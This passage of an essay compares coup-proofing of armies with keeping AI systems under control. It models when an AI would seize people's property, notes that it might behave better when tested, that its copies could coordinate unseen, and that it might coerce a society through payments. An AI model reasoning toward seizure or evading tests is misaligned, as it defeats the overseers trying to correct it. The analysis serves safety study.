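Who receives the money may also matter. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers would lead it. For example, a budget that makes generals rich might do little for the captains who command the tanks.

### Teaching an AI values, and trading with it

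Training in values is the AI counterpart of professional norms. Developers describe how the system should behave, give it examples and reward answers that fit. The delivery company might want an AI that reports its own mistakes and accepts correction even when nobody is checking. If the training worked, the AI would still behave well after it stopped needing the company's servers.

The academies show two ways this could go wrong. An AI that learns to serve the company's true interests might overrule managers who seem to be damaging those interests, as Turkish officers overruled governments. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* makes the general point that principled agents are no help if they have the wrong principles. Values can also be too vague to settle a case. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, observe that American generals support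 civilian control but have thought little about how it works. An AI might sincerely accept oversight and still not know what to do when two managers give it opposite orders.

The AI may also learn to care about a measurement instead of what it measures, which Mohseni calls care through a proxy. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to customers' welfare, but has learned to value their satisfaction score instead. If only half of that score reflects their real welfare, the AI's effective alignment is about 0.82. If only a tenth does, it is about 0.47.

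Feaver's account corresponds most closely to monitoring an AI and penalising it for what it does wrong. This works only if the penalty matters to the AI and somebody is able to impose it, as Truman was but Pakistan's prime minister was not.

The closest equivalent to paying an AI is letting it earn and own things. Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts and hold property. People and AI could then trade repeatedly, and each would have a reason to avoid conflict, which would end the trade. Mohseni objects that such rights protect people only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules.

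Suppose an AI gains 10 units of output a year from trading with people, or could seize 60 units at once and end the trade. Over ten years the trade is worth 100 units, so the AI keeps its contracts. If it later learns to do half of what people did for it, the trade is worth only 50, and the AI gains more by seizing people's property. A court that could impose a penalty of 20 would give the AI reason to keep its contracts again, but only until the value of trade fell below 40 or the AI grew strong enough to ignore the court.

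Salib and Goldstein accept part of this limit. They set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their proposal is therefore mainly a way to use mutual dependence while it lasts. Like paying an army too well, it also risks weakening that dependence, because an AI with its own money could rent servers or buy chips that no regulator controls.

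### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nothing from people and they cannot threaten it, they are better off than before AI only if it cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it must care. The AI's payoff is

(1 − a) × its own output + a × people's payoff,

where a is its alignment, the weight it gives to people's welfare. Giving people slightly more of the resources costs the AI output in proportion to its capability, k. It also raises people's payoff, but by less and less as they get more.

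As in the earlier example, suppose AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before. At that point, their payoff rises by 4/e, or about 1.47, per unit of resources (e is about 2.72). An AI that dominates the bargaining will go beyond a quarter only if a × 1.47 is greater than (1 − a) × k, which means that its alignment must exceed

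k / (k + 1.47).

When k is 10, the required weight is about 0.87, which means the AI must weigh people's welfare about 7 times as heavily as its own output. When k is 100, the required weight is about 0.99, and the AI must weigh people's welfare about 68 times as heavily.

A weaker bargainer does not lower the required alignment much if the AI must also gain from the relationship. If people keep a quarter of the resources, the AI loses k/4 units of output and people receive a payoff of 0.63. With a capability of 10, the AI gains from this only if its alignment is above about 0.80.

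| AI's capability | Lowest alignment at which both sides can gain | Alignment needed if the AI dominates the bargaining | The same, if human productivity rises as fast as capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.87 |

These numbers depend on the units. If people's payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same AI with a capability of 10 would need a weight of only about 0.40. Nobody can therefore conclude that an AI is safe because it scored 0.9 on a test. But in any units, the required weight approaches 1 if the value the AI gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people get.

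Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, and it may be false, for example if the AI has only a limited task. In simulations where AI was highly independent, bargained hard and could do people great harm, the median requirement was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it did not. The last column of the table shows another way to avoid the problem, but it works only while people's needs shrink as fast as AI improves.

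In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the value of ruling is fixed at 1 however strong the army becomes, so a general who is content enough stays loyal at any strength. But an AI with an insatiable goal gains more from taking everything as it becomes more capable, so a level of care that once kept it loyal may no longer be enough.

Having several AIs that care about people does not solve the problem. Each would rather another AI provided for people, and those that give less keep more and grow faster. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources puts less than the required weight on people's welfare, people's share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI, or are worse off. This result assumes that AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, which laws or developers could prevent.

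### Which military findings carry over

People have advantages over an AI that no ruler has had over a general. They can inspect its records and, to some extent, the calculations inside it. They can also retrain it, and if a new version starts placing strange orders, they can restore the previous version the same day.

A company can also test copies of its AI. Suppose the AI would misuse an unlocked bank account once in 500 opportunities. If the company gave 1,000 copies a simulated account, it would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one misuse. A ruler cannot stage even one realistic coup to see what a general would do. But the test works only if the AI does not behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The company can also restore an earlier version only on machines it controls.

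Other differences favour the AI. The officers at Newburgh needed letters and a meeting to find out who was on their side. Copies of one model may share an aim and reach the same decision without exchanging a message, so there may be no plot to discover. They can also act within minutes, and may eventually surpass the people who control them at everything, including persuasion and detecting lies.

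| Military finding | Effect of these differences | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A force strong enough to protect its ruler can overthrow the ruler | Strengthen it | A general is mainly better at fighting, while an AI may be better at everything |
| A grave outside threat keeps generals loyal | Leave it unusable in most cases | What endangers a company need not endanger its AI |
| Generals who know more than their rulers are harder to control | Strengthen it | The gap in knowledge may be much wider, though inspection narrows it |
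| Cutting supplies is too slow to stop a quick revolt | Strengthen it | Software can act in minutes |
| Rival forces make coups less likely to succeed | Weaken it | Copies may have no reason to resist one another |
| Creating a rival force can provoke a coup | Weaken it | People can install a monitor before they give the AI any power |
| Plotters hesitate because they don't know who will join them | Leave it unusable for copies of one model | Each copy may be able to predict the others |
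| Restrictions make an army fight worse | Strengthen it for approvals; weaken it for choosing loyalty over skill | Waiting wastes more of a fast system's time, but tests on copies can look for both loyalty and skill |
| Officers who fear a purge may strike first | Weaken it if the AI gets no warning; otherwise strengthen it | People can replace software at once, but the AI can also react at once |
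| Shared training creates shared loyalties | Strengthen it | Every copy has had exactly the same training |
| Good pay deters coups but helps them succeed | Strengthen it | Money can buy an AI more computing, and so more ability |
| Estimated yearly coup risks | Leave them unusable | They describe governments and human officers |

The finding about rival forces may still apply to AI systems built by different developers for different purposes. The company could partly check this by running two such systems together in a simulation and letting one try to take over the accounts.

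Armies are also a poor guide to what an AI takeover would look like. Rosa Brooks argues that the military is no longer the only human institution that can coerce a whole society, because so much now depends on networked computers. An AI that ran a country's payments and deliveries could coerce it without soldiers.

If an AI outmatches people at everything, their position may be closer to that of domestic animals than to that of a ruler with an army. Mohseni notes that very unequal partnerships in nature last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Cattle and dogs have become numerous under the second arrangement, but people set the terms on which they live. A ruler who loses control of an army at least loses it to other people, who need much the same things to live.
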